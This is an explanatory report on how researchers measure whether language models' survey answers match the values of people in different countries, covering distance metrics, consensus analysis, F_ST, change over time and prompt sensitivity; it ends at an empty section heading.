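| Model's answers | Model's average | Jensen-Shannon distance from A | Jensen-Shannon distance from B | Wasserstein distance from A | Wasserstein distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
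| 5 or 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 or 7 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 or 10 | 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Always 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.56 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Jensen-Shannon distance distinguishes A from B, but it ignores the order of the options. A model that answers 4 or 7 therefore scores no closer to B than one that answers 1 or 10. Wasserstein distance is better for rating scales, while Jensen-Shannon distance suits questions whose options have no order.

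The example matters in practice because models often give moderate answers. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the average reply was near the midpoint of the scale for 23 of the 63 items. An evaluator who compares only averages cannot tell whether such a model resembles a country where most people hold moderate views or one where people are divided between the two extremes.

Comparing distributions is less informative when a model nearly always picks the same option, as with the model that always disagreed about working mothers. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model's answers are closest to the Americans', but none of the three populations was as close to unanimous.

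### Which countries the answers resemble

Tao and colleagues established the usual design, though the models they tested are now outdated. They compared answers from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024), with survey results from 107 countries and territories. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was closest to Finland, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden. Jordan was the most distant country for these three models and for GPT-4. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but they differed more on the axis from traditional to secular-rational values, with no trend over time.

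Durmus and colleagues reached a similar result by comparing distributions of answers. They tested one Anthropic model, and its default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* tested a wider range of models, ten from American, Chinese and European developers, but compared them with only 11 countries. It measured alignment by correlation, which is high when a model and a country's people give higher ratings to the same questions. When the models answered in 11 languages from a general human perspective, their average correlation was 0.75 with Germany, 0.73 with the United States, 0.71 with the Netherlands and 0.68 with Japan. The next highest was Brazil, at 0.35, and the lowest was India, at 0.10.

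Japanese respondents' answers to these questions correlate strongly with German ones, though Japan is not usually considered Western. "Western bias" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the study's finding that the models' answers resemble those of several rich and fairly secular countries. Other instruments can give different results. *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes earlier work by Kharchenko and colleagues in which all five models favoured long-term orientation, a value on which Hofstede scores Japan at 88 and the United States at only 26.

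Nguyen and Ahmad's replication includes a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with older and smaller ones. Two of the 12 models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, which supports the earlier finding, although that half covers a large area. Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, lay beyond the secular edge of the plot of countries. A model's nearest country may therefore still be far from it. The exact positions are also unstable, since changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units.

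Based on these studies, the default answers of most models tested so far are probably closer to those of people in rich, secular countries than to those of people in Egypt, Jordan or India. The studies don't establish why. Chinese and European models gave answers closest to those of the same four countries as American models did, which is evidence against the developers' nationality being the main cause. The languages that developers target don't fully explain the pattern either. Meta's Llama 3.1 officially supports Hindi and Portuguese but neither Dutch nor Japanese, yet its answers were much closer to those of the Netherlands and Japan than to those of India and Brazil.

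Durmus and colleagues think English-language training data and North American raters are likely causes of the resemblance. It remained even though their model had also been trained on principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

The design also cannot show that nations are the right groups. *LLMs and Cultural Values* mentions research on American opinion in which models were least representative of people who were over 65, widowed or very religious. A model could therefore resemble young, secular people in many countries, and seem German or Dutch because Germany and the Netherlands have many such people. To detect this, an evaluator would need more than national averages; she would need to compare the model with young and old, or religious and secular, respondents in each country.

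### Naming a country in the prompt

Tao and colleagues proposed a remedy they call cultural prompting, which means naming a country in the prompt. The table shows the average distance between the model's answers and each country's, with and without cultural prompting.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Countries that became closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
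| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The remedy helped on average but left large errors. GPT-4o's remaining distance of 1.57 is about the same as the distance between its default answers and Uruguay's. As with Finland, the distance grew for Switzerland (from 0.45 to 2.48) and Taiwan (from 2.40 to 3.94).

One explanation is that the model exaggerates. Durmus and colleagues gave a model a survey question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. In the survey, about 31% of Russians called it unacceptable and 42% acceptable. By default, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, this rose to 73.9%, and "acceptable" fell to 0.5%. The model's written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. About 31%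 of Americans also called it unacceptable, so the stereotype created a difference between Russians and Americans on this answer that did not appear in the survey.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* tested whether prompting in a country's language works as well as naming the country. The table gives the correlation between the models' answers and the intended country's answers to 23 WVS questions.

| Country | Local language only | Local language and country named | English and country named |
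|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Naming the country improved the match with its survey answers more than changing the language did, and doing both was hardly better than naming the country in English. Durmus and colleagues had also found that asking questions in Russian left their model's answers closer to Americans' than to Russians'. But naming a country rarely overcame the models' defaults. When models answered in English as an Indian person, their answers correlated at 0.20 with Indians' and at 0.72 with Americans'.

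The study also compared answers to each question across the 11 countries, to see whether models gave higher ratings for countries whose people also did. Naming the country in English scored highest on this measure (0.44), followed by naming it in the local language (0.38) and using the local language alone (0.23). *LLMs and Cultural Values* suggests that models store knowledge about how cultures compare mainly in English.

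A high correlation can still hide a large error, because it doesn't show whether the answers are too high or too low overall. The same study gives average ratings of whether homosexuality is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), for ten countries. Averaged over all the models and prompts, the models' ratings correlate with people's at 0.92, but they greatly overestimate how accepting people are in most of the countries. The models' rating for Iran was 7.75, while Iranians' own average was 1.60. That was the models' lowest rating for any of the ten countries, but it was higher than people's actual average in eight of them.

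When a study pairs each country with its own language, it is hard to separate the influence of the country from that of the language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) has a better design. It tests GPT-5.4 and three other models in English for Britain, Kenya and the United States, and in Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, so the country changes while the language stays the same.

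Newer models may do better when the prompt names a country. Daryani and colleagues tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 40 countries. The models generally placed each country close to its most recent surveyed position, though usually a few years behind it. The improvement may be partly due to a change in method. Tao and colleagues had GPT answer as one average person, while Daryani and colleagues asked for the percentage of the population that would choose each option, which models tend to do more accurately.

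Accuracy also depends on the subject. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' answers with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. The models matched public opinion fairly well on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Adding demographic details to the prompt or using a local language reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. A company that wants to know how a model handles religion in Sri Lanka would learn little from the model's average score across all subjects.

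### What default answers should match

When a prompt specifies an Indian respondent, a good result matches what Indians say. When it specifies no country, it is much less clear what a model should match. A model cannot be close to every country at once, although Tao and colleagues call its distance from each country "cultural bias", which suggests that less distance is always better. GPT-4o's default answers were 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, so the two countries must be at least 3.90 apart. Any point on the map is therefore at least 1.95 from one of them, and moving the model towards Jordan would eventually take it away from Finland.

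An evaluator might instead want a model to match all countries equally well. *CultureBank* reports how much a model's similarity varies between countries, and treats less variation as better balance. This measure would reveal a model that matches a few countries well and the rest poorly. But a model that is equally unlike every country would also score well, so the measure is useful only alongside the average similarity.

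The world average is another possible target. Someone would have to decide whether India and Iceland count equally or in proportion to their populations, and the result might represent very few people. On homosexuality, the average of the ten countries was 4.64, and only Brazil's average was within 1.5 points of it. A model could instead answer at random, giving each answer as often as the world's population does. This would match the distribution, but a user who asked for advice would get an arbitrary opinion.

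Adapting answers to the user's country avoids some of these problems but creates others. The model has to know where the user is from, and it may apply a stereotype, as the example about Russians shows. Even if the model has an accurate national average, the user's own values may differ from it.

For many moral questions, a model's most helpful default may be to explain that people disagree and why. Survey scoring has no good way to credit this. If the model declines to choose, the evaluator records a missing answer. If it chooses "depends on the situation", it is scored as less similar to every country where most people took a side.

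Durmus and colleagues make no definitive claim about the ideal level of representation. *LLMs and Cultural Values* treats a closer match as the goal only when the prompt asks for a particular culture. This seems right, because whether a closer match is an improvement depends on the question. The models gave an average rating of 1.40 out of 10 when asked whether it is justifiable for parents to beat children, while Egyptians gave 3.87 and Germans 1.51. A developer would have to make a model more tolerant of beating children to bring its default answer closer to the Egyptian one.

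## Measuring disagreement within countries and change over time

Egyptians gave beating children an average rating of 3.87, but a developer can't tell from that average how much Egyptians agree about it or whether their views are changing. Some recent studies still use the survey data but don't represent each country with a single, fixed value.

Comparing whole distributions shows how much people disagree on each question, but not whether people who disagree on one question also disagree on others. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the people say that children suffer when their mother works, and half say that God is very important in their lives. In the first country, the same people give both answers, so the population has two camps. In the second, the two answers are unrelated. Each question has the same distribution in both countries, so an evaluator can tell the countries apart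 only by comparing individuals' answers to both questions together.

### Recovering an answer key from agreement

Cultural consensus theory compares people in this way. Anthropologists use it to study shared knowledge, such as the medicinal uses of plants, when they don't know the right answers or which informants are reliable. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate both from the interviews alone. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

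The reasoning is simplest for true-or-false questions. Suppose that person $i$ knows the answer to a share $d_i$ of the questions and guesses the rest at random. Two people always match when both know the answer, and otherwise match half the time. The share of matching answers is therefore

$$m_{ij}=d_i d_j+\tfrac12(1-d_i d_j),\qquad\text{so}\qquad 2m_{ij}-1=d_i d_j$$

If Ana and Ben match on 86% of the questions, Ana and Caro on 77%, and Ben and Caro on 74%, the three products are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The only positive values that give these products are 0.9 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben and 0.6 for Caro. The researcher can therefore tell who is best informed without knowing any of the correct answers, and can reconstruct the answer key by giving Ana's answers the most weight. *Culture as Consensus* reports good results on familiar subjects with as few as four informants.

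Pothugunta and Lalor's *Carefully Considering Culture* adapts the theory to survey answers on a scale. The researchers first correlate every pair of respondents' answers across all the questions on a subject. These correlations form the agreement matrix $A$, which has one row and one column per respondent. An eigendecomposition then breaks $A$ into separate patterns of agreement, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that measures its strength. The strongest pattern is the first eigenvector, $v$, which contains one number for each respondent. From it, they calculate respondent $n$'s competence score:

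$$c_n=\frac{\lvert v_n\rvert}{Q_{99}}$$

$Q_{99}$ is the 99th percentile of these numbers, ignoring their signs, so nearly all scores fall between 0 and 1. The consensus answer to question $m$ is an average of the answers $R_{nm}$, weighted by competence, and the variance explained ($VE$) measures how strong the consensus is:

$$\tilde y_m=\frac{\sum_n c_n R_{nm}}{\sum_n c_n}\qquad\qquad VE=\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r\lambda_r}$$

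If every pair of respondents correlates at 0.5, the first pattern explains about 50% of the variance, so $VE$ is roughly the typical agreement between two people.

"Competence" is a misleading word for values. An Iraqi who disagrees with most other Iraqis about working mothers has a different opinion rather than a wrong answer. Pothugunta and Lalor therefore warn that a high score means closeness to the majority, not better cultural knowledge.

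The formulas can also make a divided country look united. If two equal camps give exactly opposite answers to every question, each correlation is +1 or −1, and a single pattern explains all the variance. Everyone also gets a competence score of 1, because the competence formula ignores minus signs. The consensus answer would lie halfway between the camps, an answer that nobody gave. Researchers can detect this by checking whether the first eigenvector has both positive and negative entries. They can also use later versions of the theory, described in Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), that allow for several sets of consensus answers in one population.

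A more common check is to divide the first eigenvalue by the second. Researchers read a ratio above 3 as evidence of one shared culture. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied this check to simulated people. For each of 20 countries, a model played four personas, who judged 310 moral dilemmas. Every country's panel of personas passed easily, though on average the personas split on one dilemma in ten, and in some countries on one in three. Passing shows that the four personas are consistent with one another, but it is not evidence that a country's people share a culture, since the same model produced all four.

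### Agreement among people and among models

Pothugunta and Lalor compared people and models on 146 World Values Survey (WVS) questions in 12 domains. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands), which they call single-culture, and five with more diversity (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States), which they call multi-culture. For each country and domain, they estimated one consensus from the survey respondents and another from the models, then checked how often the two consensus answers rounded to the same whole number. They also subtracted the human $VE$ from the models' $VE$, so a positive difference means that the models agreed with one another more than people did.

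| Domain | Matching answers, single-culture | Difference in $VE$, single-culture | Matching answers, multi-culture | Difference in $VE$, multi-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | +0.121 | 80% | +0.228 |
| Religious values | 80% | +0.176 | 100% | +0.167 |
| Science and technology | 48% | +0.150 | 36% | +0.202 |
| Ethical values | 50% | −0.216 | 34% | −0.101 |
| Happiness | 36% | −0.305 | 44% | −0.031 |

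On corruption and religion, the models' answers usually matched the human consensus, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. On science and technology, they also agreed more than people did, but mostly on different answers. On ethical values, they agreed less than people did, and their answers usually did not match the human consensus. Comparing averages would not have distinguished the last two cases, because it would have shown only that the models' answers differed from people's.

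The models' "population" for each country consists of 60 rows of data, from ten models that each answered six versions of the prompt. Five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The rows vary because the models and prompt wordings differ, whereas the survey responses vary because people differ.

Most of the prompts also asked how "someone from" a country would answer. Ten experts on Germany who know that Germans disagree about religion could still all give the same reply, because each would name the most typical answer. Strong agreement among the models therefore doesn't show that any of them would predict that Germans mostly agree. An evaluator could test this by asking each model what percentage of Germans would choose each option.

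The happiness result needs a different explanation because the questions under that label are about how often respondents or their families have gone without food, medicine, a cash income or safe shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. Dutch and Japanese people probably agree so strongly because few of them have gone hungry. Their agreement reflects prosperity more than shared values, and models that fail to reproduce it are wrong about living conditions.

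Corruption and happiness have only five questions each, so the 88% for corruption is 22 matches out of 25. A common rule of thumb for consensus analysis is to use at least 20 questions. With five, the respondents' answers can contain at most four independent patterns, and the first must explain at least 25% of the variance even if everyone answers at random. The matching score also depends on the number of answer options. Corruption questions have four and science questions have ten, so being off by one point is a smaller error on science than on corruption, but both count as failures to match.

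Pothugunta and Lalor also added the 60 rows of model answers to each country's survey responses and scored people and models against one joint consensus. People had the highest average competence in five domains, including happiness, migration and social norms, while some models beat the human average in other domains. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, for example, scored highly on economic and ethical values. A model can outscore most citizens on this measure by always giving the typical answer.

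### Survey answers as gene variants

Grouping countries by ethnic diversity assumes that ethnic groups have different values. A statistic from population genetics can test this kind of assumption, because it measures how much any two groups differ relative to the variety inside them. Geneticists call it the fixation index, or $F_{ST}$, and use it to compare how common each gene variant is in different populations. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, applied it to the WVS by treating each question as a place in the genome and each answer as a variant. The formula is

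$$F_{ST}=\frac{H_T-H_g}{H_T}$$

$H_g$ is the probability that two people from the same group give different answers, averaged over the groups. $H_T$ is the same probability for two people drawn from all the groups together.

Suppose that 80% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size answer yes to a question. Two people from the first group differ with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$, and two from the second with probability $2\times0.4\times0.6=0.48$, so $H_g$ is 0.40. In the combined population 60% say yes, which makes $H_T$ equal to $2\times0.6\times0.4=0.48$. The distance is

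$$F_{ST}=\frac{0.48-0.40}{0.48}\approx0.17$$

About a sixth of the diversity is therefore between the groups, and the rest is within them. The distance is 0 when two groups split the same way, and 1 when everyone in one group says yes and everyone in the other says no. For the item on working mothers, with the answers reduced to agree or disagree, the distance between the American and Iraqi samples is about 0.20.

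Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged $F_{ST}$ over many questions, using answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. They merged answers such as "strongly agree" and "agree", because people in some countries choose extreme options more readily whatever the question. Merging them also makes the measure less sensitive to how strongly people hold a view.

| Groups compared | Cultural $F_{ST}$ |
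|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 0.026 |
| United States and Colombia | 0.102 |
| United States and Sweden | 0.115 |
| United States and Egypt | 0.234 |
| Colombia and Sweden | 0.261 |
| Regions of the United States, average | 0.01 |
| Regions of China, average | 0.05 |
| Regions of the European Union, average | 0.09 |
| Regions of India, average | 0.11 |

Indian regions differ from one another about as much as Sweden differs from the United States, so a single average for India leaves out much of the country's variation. American regions hardly differ, although Pothugunta and Lalor class the United States as multi-culture. The two findings are compatible because ethnic groups with different values may live side by side in every region. How diverse a country appears can therefore depend on how its people are grouped.

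$F_{ST}$ uses the frequency of each answer, so it can also distinguish countries with similar averages. Brazil and Turkey have almost the same score for individualism in Hofstede's data (38 and 37), but Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that Brazilians' beliefs vary more.

The statistic also connects the two definitions of culture, because it describes groups, as a group-level account requires, but explains their differences by the transmission of information. In genetics, $F_{ST}$ measures how far populations are from what random mating across the whole population would produce. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* interprets the cultural version as how far groups are from what one would expect if people learned from one another across the whole population. A high value then suggests that Swedes learn mostly from Swedes and Colombians from Colombians.

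But this explanation is an assumption that the calculation doesn't test. Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers are, strictly speaking, comparable to an organism's visible traits rather than its genes, because the answers result from a mixture of culture, genes and personal experience. If every rat in one group on the Po dives for molluscs and no rat in another group does, $F_{ST}$ for diving is 1, even if hunger alone explains the difference.

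### Distance from the United States

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, used these distances to study a GPT model. They collected 1,000 answers from the model to each WVS question and measured its similarity to people in 65 countries by correlating its average answers with theirs. Across the 49 countries with both figures, this similarity had a correlation of −0.70 with $F_{ST}$ distance from the United States, so GPT's answers tended to resemble people's less in more distant countries.

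This study used $F_{ST}$ only to measure the distance between countries. Calculating it for GPT would have meant treating 1,000 answers from one model as a population. The result also doesn't show that American culture causes the resemblance. Similarity to GPT correlated even more strongly with national income per person and with the United Nations' Human Development Index (0.85 for each). Countries close to the United States on this scale tend to be rich, so a model whose answers resembled those of rich countries for some other reason could produce the same decline.

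The pattern extended beyond opinions. Atari and colleagues gave GPT sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. Pairing hair with beard groups them by category, while pairing hair with shampoo groups them by use. People in Western countries group by category more often than people elsewhere do, and GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

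Researchers can also test whether a model represents similar countries similarly. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how far apart 43 countries are in the internal states of three models (the numbers a model computes while processing text). It compared these distances with the distances between the countries' WVS answers. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, and controlling for geography lowered them by only 0.06 to 0.10. The models evidently hold some information about which countries have similar values, beyond what geography explains. A model could have this knowledge whatever its default answers were.

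A study presented at a machine learning conference in 2026 applied similar reasoning to facts. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an artificial intelligence university in Abu Dhabi, describes the study. The researchers asked eight models about 170 countries in nine domains, such as food, religion and currency, and used consensus theory to measure how far the answers for different countries overlapped. All eight models treated national dishes as almost as particular to each country as its currency, whereas neighbouring cuisines share ingredients and methods. The study tests whether models know how countries' customs are related and does not measure values.

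### Where models place countries now

All these studies treat each country as if it had one set of values. Daryani and colleagues instead tested whether models can accurately estimate how values have changed. They chose 40 countries that the WVS surveyed at least three times between about 1999 and 2023, which gave them 134 country-waves (one country in one wave of the survey). They calculated each country's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map in every wave and compared it with estimates by three American models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) and one Chinese model (Qwen3.6-Plus).

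The models gave the probability of each possible answer for a described population, typically one such as "adults living in Argentina in 2017", rather than answering as individuals. Other versions of the prompt named the country without a year or mentioned only "a population of adults". The researchers asked each question ten times and averaged the results. If a country's survey had left out a question, the researchers also left it out of the model's score for that country. They could therefore keep countries such as Egypt and Iraq, although Iraq's position is based on only eight of the usual 13 components.

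| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the latest survey | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.238 |
| Average lag, in years | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Share of change captured, ten steadily moving countries | 56% | 45% | 58% | 68% |
| Gain from having steps in the right order | 0.123 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

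When the prompt named a country without a year, the models' estimates were 0.15 to 0.24 from the country's latest surveyed position. These errors are moderate, since the average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map. When the prompt named no country, the errors rose to between 0.49 and 0.62. The models' estimates for "a population of adults" were close to their estimates for Argentina, Uruguay or Taiwan and, for every model except Claude, to those for the United States.

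Accuracy varied more between countries than between models. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. A shortage of text is unlikely to be the main reason, since plenty of Japanese and Korean writing is available online. Three of the four models also placed countries too far towards self-expression values. Earlier studies found that models' default answers lean the same way.

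To measure lag, Daryani and colleagues found which past wave was closest to the model's undated estimate for each country. They left out four countries that had barely changed. On average, the closest wave was between 4.5 and 7 years older than the latest one, which suggests that models describe countries as they used to be.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The lag can't be negative, because an estimate can't be closest to a survey that hasn't happened yet, so any error that makes an older wave closest raises the average. Of the 36 remaining countries, 22 had three waves and 14 had four. Choosing a wave at random for each country would give an average lag of 1.19 waves and select the latest wave 30% of the time. Claude's average lag was 0.97 waves (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.25), and its estimate was closest to the latest wave for 36% of countries, so its lag is hard to distinguish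 from chance. Gemini and Qwen did clearly better than chance, with median lags of zero.

On average, Claude's estimates were a distance of 0.180 from the latest wave, 0.184 from the one before and 0.227 from the one before that. They fit the two most recent waves about equally well and older waves worse.

### How far and when countries moved

The tests of change used the prompts that named both country and year. In ten countries, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, values had moved steadily in one direction. The models estimated the right direction but only 45% to 68% of the actual change. In Russia, Colombia, Cyprus and the Philippines, where little had changed, every model estimated more change than the survey recorded. A model that estimated a similar, moderate change for every country would make both errors.

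Such a model could still appear to track change, because most countries moved in the same general direction, towards secular and self-expression values. Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether the models matched the direction of each country's movement in each period. They compared each step in a model's path with the country's real step over the same years and scored the match by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. They then shuffled the model's steps into the wrong periods and scored them again.

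Suppose a country first becomes more secular and then moves the same distance towards self-expression. A model that predicts both changes correctly scores 1 with its predictions in the right order and 0 with them swapped. A model that predicts equal shifts in both directions in each period scores 0.71 either way. The difference between a model's scores in the right and swapped orders therefore measures how well it predicts the timing of changes.

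Gemini gained 0.123 and Claude 0.085, though Claude's confidence interval only just excluded zero. GPT's gain of 0.049 was not statistically significant, and Qwen's was close to zero. Most countries had only three waves, which leaves two steps to swap. In the 14 countries with four waves, Gemini (0.204), Claude (0.158) and GPT (0.101) all had larger, statistically significant gains. Only Gemini's gain remained significant in every version of the test. Qwen had captured the largest share of change in the steadily moving countries, so an evaluator who measured only distance travelled would have ranked it first, even though it showed the least knowledge of timing.

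Reversals are a harder test because a model can't reproduce them by continuing a general trend. The researchers found six countries whose values had moved one way and then sharply back: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. To avoid counting chance results, they required a second measure of the same values to change direction too, which ruled out Vietnam. They counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey wave and covered at least half the real distance around the turn.

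The models did this in four of 24 cases. Claude and GPT reproduced Japan's reversal, GPT reproduced Indonesia's, and Gemini reproduced Jordan's. In three other cases the turn was sharp enough but the movement was too small. Claude's path for Zimbabwe, for instance, turned by 150 degrees but covered only 19% of the distance. The total of seven sharp turns is below the eight expected by chance, since a path with steps in random directions would turn that sharply a third of the time.

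Adding the latest survey year to the prompt barely changed how accurately the models placed countries. Daryani and colleagues note that a model may still have stored historical information in a form that a simple instruction about the year doesn't bring out.

### Change and transmission

If people acquire their values from others, those values can change when they start listening to different people. A country's average therefore reflects what its people had learned by the time of the survey. A model that matched Iraqis in 2018 might misrepresent them now, and one that describes them correctly today could score badly against the 2018 survey. Evaluators should therefore report the survey's year along with the country, and avoid treating the result as a permanent fact about the model or the people.

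Daryani and colleagues add that a model which gives a society nearly the same values for 1999 and 2023 makes a temporary position look like a fixed trait of that society. A Turkish student who asked such a model about her grandparents' generation could conclude that Turks had always held roughly their current views.

Trend data still don't show how values change. The WVS interviews a new sample in each wave, so a national average can move because people changed their minds, younger people replaced older ones, or people moved in and out of the country. Even when people change their minds, they may not have learned the new view from anyone. Several former Soviet countries moved towards survival and traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. Some people may have picked up these values from neighbours or politicians, while others may have adopted them because they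 lost a job. Only the first group's change is cultural under the transmission definition, but the survey records both the same way.

A model's estimates are even weaker evidence of how the model acquired its own values. When GPT-5.5 gives different percentages for Turkey in 2001 and in 2018, the model is the same for both prompts. It may have learned the difference from Turkish writing of both periods or from a published table of WVS results, but in either case the percentages reflect its information about Turks.

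## Whether survey answers show values that belong to the model

Researchers usually treat a model's default answers as facts about the model, unlike its estimates of Turkish opinion, which are about Turks. Treating default answers this way makes sense only if the model would answer much the same way tomorrow and to slightly different versions of the question.

Psychologists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A program that always prints "disagree" gives reliable answers but has no view on any survey question. Reliable answers are therefore not enough to show that a model has a value, but without them an evaluator has little reason to think it does.

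### Changing how the question looks

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered, and changed only the presentation. In one version of "How important is religion in your life?", option 1 was "very important" and option 4 was "not at all important", and another version reversed the order. They also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of the option.

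To judge the size of the shifts, the researchers put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114, about a third of a step on a four-point scale. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than this, so an evaluator who reversed the options could find that the same model was closest to a different country.

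The order of options affects people too. But respondents in every country answer much the same questionnaire, so an effect that pushes everybody in one direction largely cancels out when researchers compare countries. It doesn't cancel out when they compare a country with a model that reacts differently to the format.

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers to value questions are especially sensitive to changes in the prompt. They asked models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families questions about values and questions with a correct answer, including some about cultural facts. They measured consistency as the share of versions of a question on which a model gave its most common answer.

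| What changed | Questions with a correct answer | Questions about values |
|---|---|---|
| Some words, to near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| The wording of the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| The layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| The order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Average of all seven kinds of change | 0.849 | 0.787 |

A model that always picked the third of four options would have a consistency of 0.25 if the options rotated through every position. The models were not far above this on value questions. The instability therefore seems to come more from how models handle a list of options than from how they understand the question.

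### Preferences shown in a task

Khan and colleagues also tested models without asking about values directly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to produce 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the 600 pairs. The researchers varied whether a model compared two letters or rated each alone, how many points the rating scale had, whether the model gave reasons first, and whether it played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

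These four changes had a statistically significant effect in 14 of the 24 combinations of change and dimension. The largest effect came from asking for reasons, which shifted the preference between long-term and short-term orientation. Khan and colleagues call the change of role trivial, but an applicant and a manager may reasonably want different things from a letter. A letter with a "short-term" tone may also be worse as a letter. Some of the shifts could therefore be sensible responses to a different task, but they still make it hard to infer a cultural preference from any one version.

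The answer options can also determine the conclusion. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan, using prompts that made the model choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to save a person from one country or another, using every pair of the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a middle option, the model again ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option every time.

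The second result is probably a better guide to how GPT-4o would answer a user who asked. But the forced choices are still informative, because a model with no leaning should have treated the countries about equally in those too. A leaning that appears only when the model is forced to choose could still matter in tasks that require a choice, such as ranking job applicants. The item on working mothers also has no middle option, so a model that would otherwise describe the question as open has to take a side.

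### Extrapolation and steering

Researchers often test a few values and draw conclusions about a whole culture. To test this practice, Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models, which answered Hofstede's questionnaire as people from those countries. A clustering program then grouped the countries using all six dimensions, and again using every smaller set of dimensions. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance, while those based on most of the dimensions scored above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of that rise is automatic, since five of the six dimensions make up most of the data behind the full grouping.

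The real countries' scores showed the same pattern, so this test doesn't reveal a weakness peculiar to models. We can infer little about a country's other scores from knowing that it is individualist. The result is still a good reason not to infer a model's views on the family from its answers to ten questions about other things.

In the last test, the models answered as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. On average, the distance between their answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between different countries' answers. The ratio fell to 1.94 after an automatic tool improved the prompt using half of the human data. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for Jordanians, for example, than a model prompted to answer as a Jordanian.

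This comparison is harsher than it sounds, because a model picks one option while GlobalOpinionQA holds national percentages, which give each country an average. A real person would also do badly. On the item about working mothers, Americans are typically 0.24 from their country's average on the same 0-to-1 scale, and Iraqis are typically 0.33 from theirs. If country averages have a standard deviation of 0.114, two countries typically differ by about 0.16. So if this item is representative, a real respondent would be 1.5 to 2 times as far from her own country's average as two countries are from each other, which is close to the ratio of 1.94.

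The ratio of 6.14 is much too large for this explanation. The prompt may have contributed by encouraging exaggeration, since the model was instructed to convince readers that a typical person from the country had chosen the answer.

### Noise on the cultural map

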